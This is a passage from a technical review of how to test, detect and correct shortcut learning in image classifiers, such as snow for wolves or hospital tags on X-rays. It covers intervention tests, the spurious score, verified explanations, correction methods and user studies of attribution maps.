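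## Testing a suspected feature by changing it

A LIME map that highlights snow, or an ACE list with snow near the top, suggests that the classifier relies on snow, but this is still a hypothesis. LIME alters the photograph, but what it puts in place of the hidden regions can itself change the output. Removing a concept from a layer's activations shows how the rest of the network responds to the changed activations, but not what the classifier would do with a photograph that lacked the feature. In an intervention test, the investigator checks the hypothesis by changing only the snow in the photograph and recording the new prediction.

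*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) illustrates the reasoning with a hiring experiment. Researchers sent faculty résumés for a lab manager job that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer. The faculty were significantly more likely to favour John, and since nothing else differed, the name must have caused the preference.

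Changing only one thing in an image is hard. Pasting snow into a photo, for example, also adds a hard edge, changes the brightness, and covers whatever was underneath. Each test therefore needs a control that makes the same unwanted changes without changing the suspected feature.

Combining explanation methods doesn't remove the need for a test. Shukla's method CAVLI combines LIME with TCAV to measure how much the superpixels that matter for "cow" overlap with those that match a concept such as grassland. A large overlap is a good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the grass, but the user still has to change the grass to find out whether it does.

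### Four kinds of change and their controls

| Change | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the feature in | add snow to a husky on grass | paste gravel of the same size and shape in the same place |
| Remove the feature | inpaint a hospital tag | inpaint an equally large area elsewhere in the background |
| Swap the background | move a wolf from snow to grass | move the wolf to a different patch of snow |
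| Alter the image with a generator | turn the snow into grass | pass the image through the generator without asking for a change |

Pasting a feature into an image tests whether it can make the classifier assign the image to a class, while removing it tests whether a prediction depends on it. The results can differ. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on a COVID-19-negative and a COVID-19-positive X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose greatly for the negative X-ray but hardly changed for the positive one. Someone who had tested only the positive X-ray might have concluded that the classifier didn't rely on the marker.

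When pasting a feature into images, it helps to use many different patches and to put them where the feature normally occurs. If every image gets the same patch of snow, the classifier may be responding to something particular to that patch rather than to snow. For a hospital tag, a second control with different letters would show whether the classifier responds to that particular tag or to any text.

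Inpainting meant to remove a feature can restore it, as it may do with snow, so someone has to check the edited images before trusting a null result.

Swapping the background lets the user test every combination of animal and surroundings. The Waterbirds collection does this with birds cut out of one set of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds from another. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which bird and background match in 98% of the training images, and tests on 250 images of each combination. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, differed by 24 percentage points between the best and worst combinations, compared with 3 points for the same design trained on balanced data. Both networks were tested on images with the same cut edges, so the edges can't explain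 why the first network's gap was so much larger.

Image generators can make subtler edits. The user can ask for a specific edit, such as grass instead of snow, or a counterfactual explainer can search on its own for a small, realistic change that makes the classifier switch to another class. Delzer and Bender show two generated images for a smile classifier whose training images had a bolder watermark on most smiling faces. In one, the person now smiles. In the other, the mouth stays the same but the watermark becomes bolder, which suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

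The explainer they used, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, changes the image step by step through a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, which keeps the result realistic. It takes its directions from a smoothed copy of the classifier. Following the original classifier's gradients can produce an adversarial example, an image with barely visible changes that flip the prediction but correspond to no recognisable feature. (Another counterfactual explainer has the abbreviation ACE, for Adversarial Visual Counterfactual Explanations. It has nothing to do with the ACE that groups image pieces into concepts.)

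Generators often change more than the user asked for. A generator asked to replace snow may also darken the dog's coat, and running the image through it without requesting an edit won't reveal that. People who don't know the classifier's predictions should compare each edited image with the original and discard those in which the animal has changed.

### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues needed classifiers with a known shortcut to test explanation methods on. In one case they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty and trained a classifier on the result. To check that a classifier had really picked up the planted shortcut, they defined the spurious score:

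$$\text{score} = P\bigl(\hat y(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is an image without the shortcut, $x^{+}$ is the same image with the shortcut added, $\hat y$ is the predicted class, and $j$ is the class that the shortcut accompanied in training. The score is the share of images whose prediction changes to $j$ when the shortcut is added, counting only images that the classifier did not already assign to $j$.

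In the experiment, a classifier counted as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85 for any of three planted signals (a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background). It counted as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. These thresholds pick out clear cases, but they are unsuitable as safety limits because a diagnostic system whose highest score is 0.3, for the tag, falls into neither group, and adding the tag would still change three in ten of the diagnoses tested.

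Here is an invented example. A user collects 200 photographs of huskies without snow, none of which the classifier labels "wolf", and pastes snow into each one. The classifier now labels 172 of them "wolf", so the score is 172/200 = 0.86. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{200}} \approx 0.025$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.81 to 0.91. The interval includes 0.85, so the sample can't settle whether the true score exceeds that threshold. Narrowing the interval to 0.01 on either side would take about 4,600 photographs. In most audits this would be wasted effort, because even 0.81 is far too high to ignore.

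The score alone doesn't establish that the snow caused the change, because it is defined without a control. The user could add one by also pasting gravel of the same size and shape into the same 200 photographs.

| | "Wolf" with gravel | Not "wolf" with gravel |
|---|---|---|
| "Wolf" with snow | 12 | 160 |
| Not "wolf" with snow | 6 | 22 |

The gravel turns 18 huskies into wolves, a share of 0.09, so snow has an additional effect of 0.77. Only the photographs on which the two edits disagree contribute to this difference. With $b = 160$, $c = 6$ and $n = 200$, its standard error is

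$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.034$$

which gives an interval from about 0.70 to 0.84. If gravel had turned 150 huskies into wolves, the spurious score would still have been 0.86, but most of it would have come from pasting something into the picture.

The score also depends on the starting images. Huskies look like wolves, so a small effect from the snow may be enough to change the label, while photographs of buses would probably give a much lower score. The intervals assume that the photographs are independent, which is false if the 200 pictures show the same 20 dogs. Even if the score is near zero, the classifier may still rely on snow. Adding snow could raise the probability of "wolf" from 0.05 to 0.45 in every photograph without changing any labels, so it's worth recording the probabilities as well.

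### Intervening on regions found by attribution

So far the user has named a feature and edited it by hand. Achara and colleagues tested whether attribution maps can be used to choose the regions to change. They trained four networks of each type on each of five image collections, with a deliberately strong link between the class and another attribute.

| Collection | Task | Attribute used as shortcut | Training images that follow the link |
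|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 90% |
| CheXpert | fluid around the lungs | sex | 90% |
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | background | 98% |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in tissue | medical centre | 97% |
| ISIC2019 | melanoma | source of the photograph | 80% |

To separate the shortcut from the task, they trained two further networks on approximately balanced data. A reference network learned the same task, and an attribute network learned to predict the shortcut attribute. They computed an attribution map for all three networks on each test image, divided the maps into a grid, and ranked the cells within each map. The next step was to remove from the audited network's ranks whatever the reference network's ranks could predict, and to do the same for the attribute network. A cell counts towards the shortcut if the two remainders deviate in the same direction there:

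$$c_i = z_{1,i}\, z_{2,i}$$

where $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ are the standardised remainders for cell $i$. Task regions come from the same calculation with the reference and attribute networks exchanged. Finally, the researchers grouped the maps of each collection into eight recurring patterns.

In the first test, they masked 32 of the 256 cells in each image, choosing those with the highest shortcut values, those with the highest task values, or random cells outside the shortcut regions. The results for ResNet-50 with the grouped maps are below, in percentage points of accuracy.

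| Collection | Accuracy before | Shortcut cells masked | Task cells masked | Random cells masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.9 | −0.7 | −10.5 | −2.4 |
| CheXpert | 76.5 | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Waterbirds | 89.1 | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 84.7 | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| ISIC2019 | 79.7 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −3.6 |

Masking the task cells usually did the most damage, which is good evidence that the task maps find something the networks need. The evidence for the shortcut maps is much weaker. If those cells carried the shortcut, masking them should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations of class and attribute. With the grouped maps, it did so in only three of the ten pairings of collection and network type. One of the three was ResNet-50 on CheXpert, where the gap narrowed by 5.9 points, but random masks narrowed it by 5.7, so this result does little to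 support the shortcut maps.

The masks may have been too small for some shortcuts. Covering an eighth of a Waterbirds image leaves much of the lake visible, and a colour cast from one hospital's equipment affects the whole image. Achara and colleagues call the masking tests inconclusive because masked images are unlike any in the training data. With a finer grid, random masks sometimes did more harm than targeted ones.

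They then left the images alone and rescaled the activations inside the fixed networks. The activations at location $i$ are multiplied by

$$\gamma_i = (1 - s_i)(1 + t_i)$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how strongly the location belongs to the shortcut or the task. This narrowed the average gap in all ten pairings, by amounts from 0.1 to 12.8 points. In three of the ten, the standard deviation across the four networks was larger than the average improvement. Repeating the procedure five times on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, cut the gap on Waterbirds from 41.6 points by 17.7. On ISIC2019 it cut a gap of 38.2 points by only 6.5.

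As a control, the researchers shuffled the shortcut values between locations, which mostly had no effect or made results worse. But the control only weakened activations, while the main intervention also strengthened those in task regions. A better control would have shuffled both, since strengthening task-region activations may account for much of the improvement.

The design also requires labels for the attribute and enough balanced data to train two more networks. A user with such data can already detect the shortcut by comparing accuracy between groups, so the maps mainly add its location. The study used layer-wise relevance propagation and related methods, so it provides no direct evidence about LIME or ACE.

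### Explanations with a proof

An intervention test covers only the changes someone tried. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a program, VeriX, that covers infinitely many changes at once. It looks for a set of pixels sufficient for a prediction, and proves that the prediction stays the same however the other pixels vary within a stated bound.

Let $A$ be the pixels in the explanation and $B$ the rest. The explanation is robust if

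$$x'_A = x_A \;\text{ and }\; \lVert x'_B - x_B \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$$

for every possible image $x'$. The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the change to the pixels in $B$. In the usual version, each of them can move up or down by at most $\varepsilon$. The tolerance $\delta$ is zero for a classifier, whose label must not change, and some acceptable error for a network that outputs a quantity. The explanation is also optimal if no pixel in $A$ is superfluous. For each one, there must be some change within the bound, to that pixel and those in $B$, that alters the prediction.

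VeriX builds the two sets one pixel at a time:

1. Change each pixel separately, measure the effect on the output, and order the pixels from least to most influential.
2. Take the next pixel and ask a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, whether any permitted change to this pixel and all those already in $B$ can alter the prediction.
3. If the verifier proves that none can, put the pixel in $B$.
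4. If the verifier finds a change that does, put the pixel in $A$ and save the altered image as a counterexample.
5. Continue until every pixel is in one of the sets.

The order matters. For example, an invented linear classifier prefers "wolf" to "husky" by a margin of 3.6. Each of its three inputs can change by one unit. Changing the snow can shift the margin by at most 3, the ear by at most 2 and the muzzle by at most 1.5.

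If the program starts with the least influential input, it can free the muzzle (1.5) and then the ear (3.5 in total). Freeing the snow as well would allow a change of 6.5, which exceeds the margin of 3.6, so the explanation is the snow. If it starts with the most influential input, it can free the snow (3), but adding the ear or the muzzle would exceed the margin, so the explanation is the ear and the muzzle. Both explanations are robust and optimal by the definition, but the second makes the classifier look as if it relies on the right features, even though it responds most strongly to snow.

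VeriX's pixel order would reveal the snow here. On handwritten digits, it also produced smaller explanations than a random order, averaging 181 pixels instead of 294. But it measures the influence of one pixel at a time, so, like leave-one-out, it can miss features that substitute for each other. Even when certain pixels are proven sufficient for a prediction, the classifier may still use the others.

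Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network for taxiing aircraft. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, and the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline so that a controller can correct its position. The network takes a greyscale image of 27 by 54 pixels and has hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the explanations marked the centreline and the more distant line at the edge. Some also included an empty area at the bottom of the image, presumably because the absence of a line there is informative. These results would reassure an engineer, but the six examples shown have errors of at most 0.2 metres, while the network's average error on its test set was 0.82 metres.

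The proof doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that modest changes in brightness, for example from the weather, wouldn't compromise taxiing. The proof applies only when the pixels in the explanation stay exactly the same, but a cloud would darken the centreline along with everything else.

The size of the permitted change seriously limits shortcut checks. Pixels could change by at most 5% in the main comparison on digits and 0.5% on traffic signs, but replacing white snow with green grass changes them by far more. A bound of 100% would cover any replacement, and Wu and colleagues show one digit for which some pixels remain irrelevant even then. For a larger network, though, that bound would probably leave nearly the whole image in the explanation. With a bound of 1%, no permitted change to the same digit could alter the prediction, so the explanation contained no pixels.

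Computing time is the other limit. VeriX needs one query per pixel, and the worst-case time for a query grows exponentially with network size. For a small convolutional network, one explanation took about 1.4 hours for a digit and 3.6 hours for a traffic sign. A faster verifier that sometimes fails to decide took 2.4 hours on a network with 106,416 ReLU units. VeriX puts undecided pixels in the explanation, which keeps the proof valid but makes the explanation larger. An image for Inception-v3 has 89,401 pixels, so one explanation would take 12 hours at half a second per query, and queries about a network that large would take much longer than half a second.

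Later work has concentrated on speed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses abstraction and refinement to look for minimal sufficient sets, reasoning about a simplified network first and restoring detail where necessary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) introduces FaVeX, a program that divides the image into pixels it proves irrelevant, pixels for which it finds a counterexample, and pixels that remain unknown. It lets the unknown pixels vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. For one digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the older kind of explanation covered a large part of the image, while the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part and pointed to a recognisable change in the digit.

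FaVeX's large networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify, so the result doesn't apply to an ordinary photograph classifier. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) continues the research on such proofs. For now, someone checking whether a large classifier relies on snow will learn more from a few hundred edited photographs than from a proof.

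### Correcting a confirmed shortcut

Once an intervention test confirms a shortcut, the most direct remedy is better training data, such as photos of wolves on grass and huskies on snow. If such photos are hard to get, the user can try to correct the existing classifier. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing this on ResNet-18 classifiers.

| Method | What it does | What the user must supply |
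|---|---|---|
| DFR | retrains the last layer on a balanced subset | shortcut labels for that subset |
| Group DRO | retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups it handles worst | shortcut labels for all training and validation images |
| P-ClArC | removes the shortcut's CAV from the activations | shortcut labels for a representative sample |
| RR-ClArC | retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to the CAV | shortcut labels for a representative sample |
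| CFKD | adds generated images that expose the shortcut | judgements on the generated images |

A shortcut label records whether an image contains the shortcut, and a group consists of the images with the same class and shortcut label. P-ClArC replaces the activations $a$ of one layer with

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top(a - z)$$

where $v$ is the CAV and $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. RR-ClArC instead adds $\lambda\,(\nabla h(a)\cdot v)^2$ to the training loss, where $h$ is the rest of the network and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the square of the derivative that TCAV uses.

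CFKD (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation) uses the counterfactual explainer to produce images that switch the classifier's answer. An expert then judges whether each image really shows the other class. If only the watermark has changed, CFKD adds the image to the training set with its original label. This makes CFKD the only one of the five that can work when every training image follows the shortcut.

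The comparison used deliberately difficult data. Apart from the follicle images, each version had 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric versions, the shortcut appeared in half the images of one class and almost none of the other. The table gives the uncorrected classifier's average accuracy over the four groups, then the change in percentage points after each correction. Methods that need shortcut labels were given correct ones.

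| Data and shortcut | Uncorrected (%) | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares (asymmetric) | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, watermark (symmetric) | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling (asymmetric) | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
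| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond hair (asymmetric) | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Tumours, hospital colour cast (symmetric) | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Tumours (asymmetric) | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles, size | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Mean change | | +4.2 | +6.6 | +10.6 | +14.3 | +19.4 |

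CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and was the only method that helped much with gender. But it is easy to underestimate how much labelling it needs. Four generated images for each of 1,000 originals require 4,000 judgements, which take about 11 hours at ten seconds each. In the experiment, a network trained on balanced data made these judgements instead of a person, so the results show what CFKD can do with a very good expert. A user who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty classifier.

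The comparison probably understates how well DFR works. Its developers recommend retraining on images that the classifier hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the comparison equal. In most cases they used 32 images, which the classifier often already labelled perfectly, so it could learn little from them. DFR came second when it was given 372 follicle images.

The other methods depend heavily on their shortcut labels. With labels from SpRAy instead of correct ones, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected classifier. P-ClArC still improved all five versions for which SpRAy gave usable labels, and retraining took only a minute or two. Choosing settings was difficult even with correct labels, because the smallest groups in most versions had only two validation images each.

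The average can also improve while one group gets worse. On the asymmetric tumour images, CFKD left the average at 75.4%, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The user should therefore repeat the intervention test with new photographs and patches after any correction, and look at each group separately.

Repeating only the TCAV calculation would be misleading. P-ClArC makes the derivative along its CAV exactly zero at the corrected layer, and RR-ClArC trains the network to make that derivative small. A low value therefore shows that the correction had its intended effect on that one direction, but the network may still detect the snow through another direction.

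The explanations are also worth repeating, because the intervention test only covers the shortcut the user already knows about. While looking for the colour cast in the tumour images, Delzer and Bender noticed that a few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric version, all of these images showed healthy tissue. A classifier that no longer used the colour cast could still have used the bar, and pasting in more colour casts would not have revealed this.

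## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts nobody suspected

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out that a developer who already knows about an artefact can compare predictions with and without it. Attribution maps therefore matter most for artefacts nobody anticipated, such as the black bar in Delzer and Bender's tumour images.

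The husky and wolf experiment is weak evidence about unsuspected shortcuts, because the snow was so obvious. Other early evidence was discouraging. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with captioned pictures, people used attribution maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, and they did little better than chance. For cabs, the network trained with correct captions relied mainly on the picture, but people who saw its maps thought the caption mattered more. The participants also had an easier task than an auditor, because the experimenters had already named both features.

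*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) adds that people were almost always right when they saw TCAV scores instead of the maps. That seems to be a misreading, because Kim and colleagues describe showing people only the maps. Kim and colleagues themselves compared the TCAV scores with the networks' measured accuracy.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports a later version of the test, in which Grad-CAM maps indicated which feature was more important 72% of the time and integrated gradients 66%. A method that draws a separate map for each named concept reached 98%. These figures may not reflect how people read the maps, because the paper refers to Kim and colleagues' experiment as the one with human subjects.

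### A planted tag, stripe and blur

Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether explanations reveal unsuspected shortcuts. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag, and they ask whether explanations could alert her.

The experiments used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five age groups, grading knee arthritis on a five-point scale, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, the researchers added a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. They used the spurious score to confirm which classifiers relied on the signal and which did not (called "sound" below), and trained five networks of each kind.

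To compare two attribution maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They then defined three measures:

- **Known-signal detection** compares the shortcut classifier's map of an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
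- **Cause for concern** compares the maps that the shortcut classifier and the sound classifier produce for an image without the signal. If the maps are alike, a user who inspects only such images has no reason to suspect anything.
- **False alarm** compares the two classifiers' maps of an image that contains the signal. If these are alike, a user could wrongly conclude that the sound classifier relies on the signal. A variant compares the sound classifier's map with the ideal map.

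They tested four gradient-based attribution methods. The table gives the results for integrated gradients, the closest of the four to LIME.

| Signal and measure | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal detection | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
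| Blur, known-signal detection | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The maps generally marked the tag when it was in the image, and the results for the stripe were similar. None of the four methods did well on the blur, where known-signal detection ranged from 0.13 to 0.35.

The false alarms are more worrying. For dogs, the shortcut classifier's map scored 0.79 for similarity to the ideal map and the sound classifier's scored 0.77, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence of a shortcut. With plain gradients, the sound classifier scored higher than the shortcut classifier, at 0.76 versus 0.71. The two classifiers were easier to tell apart on the hand X-rays.

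The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't warn a user who sees only images without the tag. But by their own rule, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the two classifiers' maps were only weakly similar, so the maps did change. I expect a real user would miss this, because they have no second classifier to compare with.

 The measure also lacks a baseline, such as the similarity between two sound classifiers trained from different random starts.

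SSIM is a questionable measure. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) computed the same measures for artificial maps on a toy problem. Ideal maps scored 1.000 on known-signal detection, but maps of pure noise still scored 0.965. The broad contrast between the tag and the blur therefore deserves more weight than the exact values in the table.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, using the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects as concepts. When they added the tag or the stripe as a concept, the scores showed that the classifier relied on it, but the blur was hard to detect even when it was included. When they tested only the parts of the hand, the shortcut classifier's scores did not differ significantly from those of the sound one. TCAV still produced fewer false alarms than the attribution maps.

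The last method, influence functions, ranks the training images by their effect on the classifier's loss for a given test image. If the test image has a tag, the top-ranked training images tend to have tags too. But the user has to choose such a test image and notice what the training images have in common. A user who doesn't may be falsely reassured, because the shortcut also raises the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class.

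### What 200 users concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers randomly chose which participants to tell about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

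| Explanation shown | Sound classifier, not told | Sound classifier, told | Shortcut classifier, not told | Shortcut classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who hadn't heard about shortcuts did not conclusively reject the shortcut classifier with any method. Among those who had heard about them, only the TCAV users rejected it. This is probably because TCAV scores a named concept, so someone looking for a tag can check its score, whereas a map still needs interpretation.

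The explanations may have helped the uninformed participants slightly. These participants gave the shortcut classifier a median rating of 3 with any explanation and 4 with none, and the paper marks the three lower ratings as statistically significant. The sound classifier's median stayed at 4 with SmoothGrad or TCAV. However, a one-point difference between medians is weak evidence, because informed participants who saw no explanation rated the shortcut classifier above the sound one for no obvious reason. A lukewarm rating of 3 would also do little to stop a hospital from installing a faulty system.

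Being willing to recommend a classifier is only an indirect sign of understanding it. Fel describes experiments with 1,150 participants that measured how well people could predict a classifier's answers. One experiment used wolves and huskies, and the classifier had mislabelled half of the examples, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the animal. Someone who has noticed that the classifier relies on snow should predict "wolf" for a husky on snow, whether or not they say they trust the classifier.

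Newer studies don't necessarily test unsuspected shortcuts either. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people marked irrelevant concepts in two classifiers that are meant to be interpretable. The instructions explained shortcuts with the example of wolves and snow, and the researchers had added some possibly spurious concepts to one classifier's list. These participants resemble Adebayo and colleagues' informed group, so their success would not show that an unprompted reviewer would notice the same problem.

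### How far the results apply to LIME

Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient methods, TCAV and influence functions. They did not test LIME, and TCAV is the only step of ACE they tested. Their results are still relevant to LIME because its maps partly agree with those of integrated gradients, although on ordinary photographs the two methods shared only two or three of their top five superpixels.

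The false alarms may be less of a problem for LIME. If a classifier ignores a tag, hiding the tag doesn't change the output, so the tag's coefficient should be close to zero, although the standard display may highlight the tag anyway. The failure on images without the signal applies equally to LIME, because it can't hide a tag that isn't there.

Zhou and colleagues, who include one of LIME's inventors, tested LIME directly. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or a blur. If each label stays correct with probability $r$, a classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

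$$\max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With random labels, a network that ignores the alteration can be expected to reach only 50% accuracy. The researchers trained 100 networks, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so these 70 must have used the alteration. A faithful map of such a network should put nearly all of its attribution in the altered region.

None of the five methods tested, including LIME, did this consistently. SHAP did best. Like LIME, it hides regions of the image, but it averages their effects using Shapley values, another measure from game theory. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in altered regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from an uninformative map.

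The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues explain that LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily construct one. A LIME map of a negative prediction may therefore highlight part of the bird, even though the network classified the image as negative because it found no watermark. They also suggest that LIME's segmentation may miss faint marks, the ones a reviewer most needs help with.

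In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) got somewhat better results on chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart and added a mark (a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area) to some or all of the positive training images. They scored each map by how much of the mark fell within its top 10% of pixels, using only images whose prediction changed when they added the mark.

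SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the lines, probably because a superpixel can cover a small tag more easily than a long thin line. The comparison also included LIME, but of the methods that work on an existing classifier, the researchers recommend SHAP. Adebayo and colleagues also tested guided backpropagation, a gradient method, which scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the mark.

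In these results, LIME-like methods look more useful for small, visible marks than Adebayo and colleagues' gradient results suggest. But Sun and colleagues knew where the mark was and used a formula to check whether the map covered it, which corresponds to known-signal detection. They left experiments with people to future work.

### Whether ACE would propose the shortcut

ACE seems better suited to the problem than TCAV because it proposes concepts that the user did not name. But it can only propose what its segmentation separates from the rest of the image. When Adebayo and colleagues ran segmentation algorithms on their altered images, the tag was a distinct segment in only 25% of the examples, and segmentation was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

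With ACE's published settings, a rate of 25% would probably be too low. A tag that supplies three pieces per photograph has to stand out in at least 17 of 50 photographs to pass the filters. At 25%, it would stand out in only 12 or 13, so ACE would discard the cluster even though every image in the class contains the tag. Pieces that combine the tag with some of its surroundings might still join the cluster and keep it from being discarded, so this needs to be tested with the complete method.

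A blurred background would be hard to notice even if ACE kept it, because stretching makes small pieces look blurred anyway.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) apply a similar approach to sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They isolate the segments of a recording that explain a classifier's decisions, have several audio-language models describe them, and use a language model to extract the concepts that recur in the descriptions. In tests on recordings with and without planted correlations, the method reliably uncovered shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. Because the concepts come with names, the reviewer doesn't have to work out what a group of segments has in common. But laughter is easy to isolate and describe, so the result doesn't show that the method would find the audio equivalent of a blur.

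### Information that people do not see

Cardozo and colleagues asked whether explanations contain any trace of an unsuspected shortcut, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reviewer with a second classifier, here called the detector, whose task is to tell from one explanation whether the network behind it relies on a shortcut. Their procedure was:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted signal and 100 that don't.
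2. Use 70 networks of each kind to produce explanations for training the detector.
3. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, using images that it has not seen.

The detector's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 means the detector did no better than guessing. The images were simple and synthetic, from one collection of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional scenes. The maps came from integrated gradients, and the concepts came from Concept Model Extraction (CME) rather than TCAV or ACE.

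| Planted signal | Maps, flat shapes | Concepts, flat shapes | Maps, 3D scenes | Concepts, 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 0.799 | 0.715 | 1.00 | 0.595 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.831 | 0.707 | 0.996 | 0.720 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.987 | 0.569 |

All of these are above chance. For the square in the 3D scenes, the detector was always right, even on images that had no square and belonged to a class the square had never appeared with. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such maps that a person could use. Relying on a shortcut evidently changed the networks' maps in places where no reviewer would look for it.

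This is a good reply to the view that explanations contain no information about unsuspected shortcuts, but an auditor can't yet use the detector. It learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect, so somebody had to know the shortcut and train those networks. The experiment doesn't show that a detector trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on snow. The two kinds of network also learned from different images, and the detector may have picked up side effects of that difference that vary from one dataset to another. Training 200 networks is feasible for simple shapes but takes much more computation for large photographs.

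The study had no human participants, so the evidence that people miss the information comes from the researchers' own inspection of the maps and from user studies such as the one by Adebayo and colleagues.

### Shortcuts missing from the inspected image

An attribution map can only highlight what is in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, for example, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images that contained sheep. The test images had no squares, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. A reviewer might have concluded that the network had relied on the right features but that this particular sheep was hard to classify.

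Bacha and George traced the mistake back to the training images. For a test image and a training image, they compute the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights $\theta$, and take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}},\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\bigr)$$

A high value of $S$ means that a small training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels shows which parts of that image produce this effect. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the gradient maps highlighted the squares.

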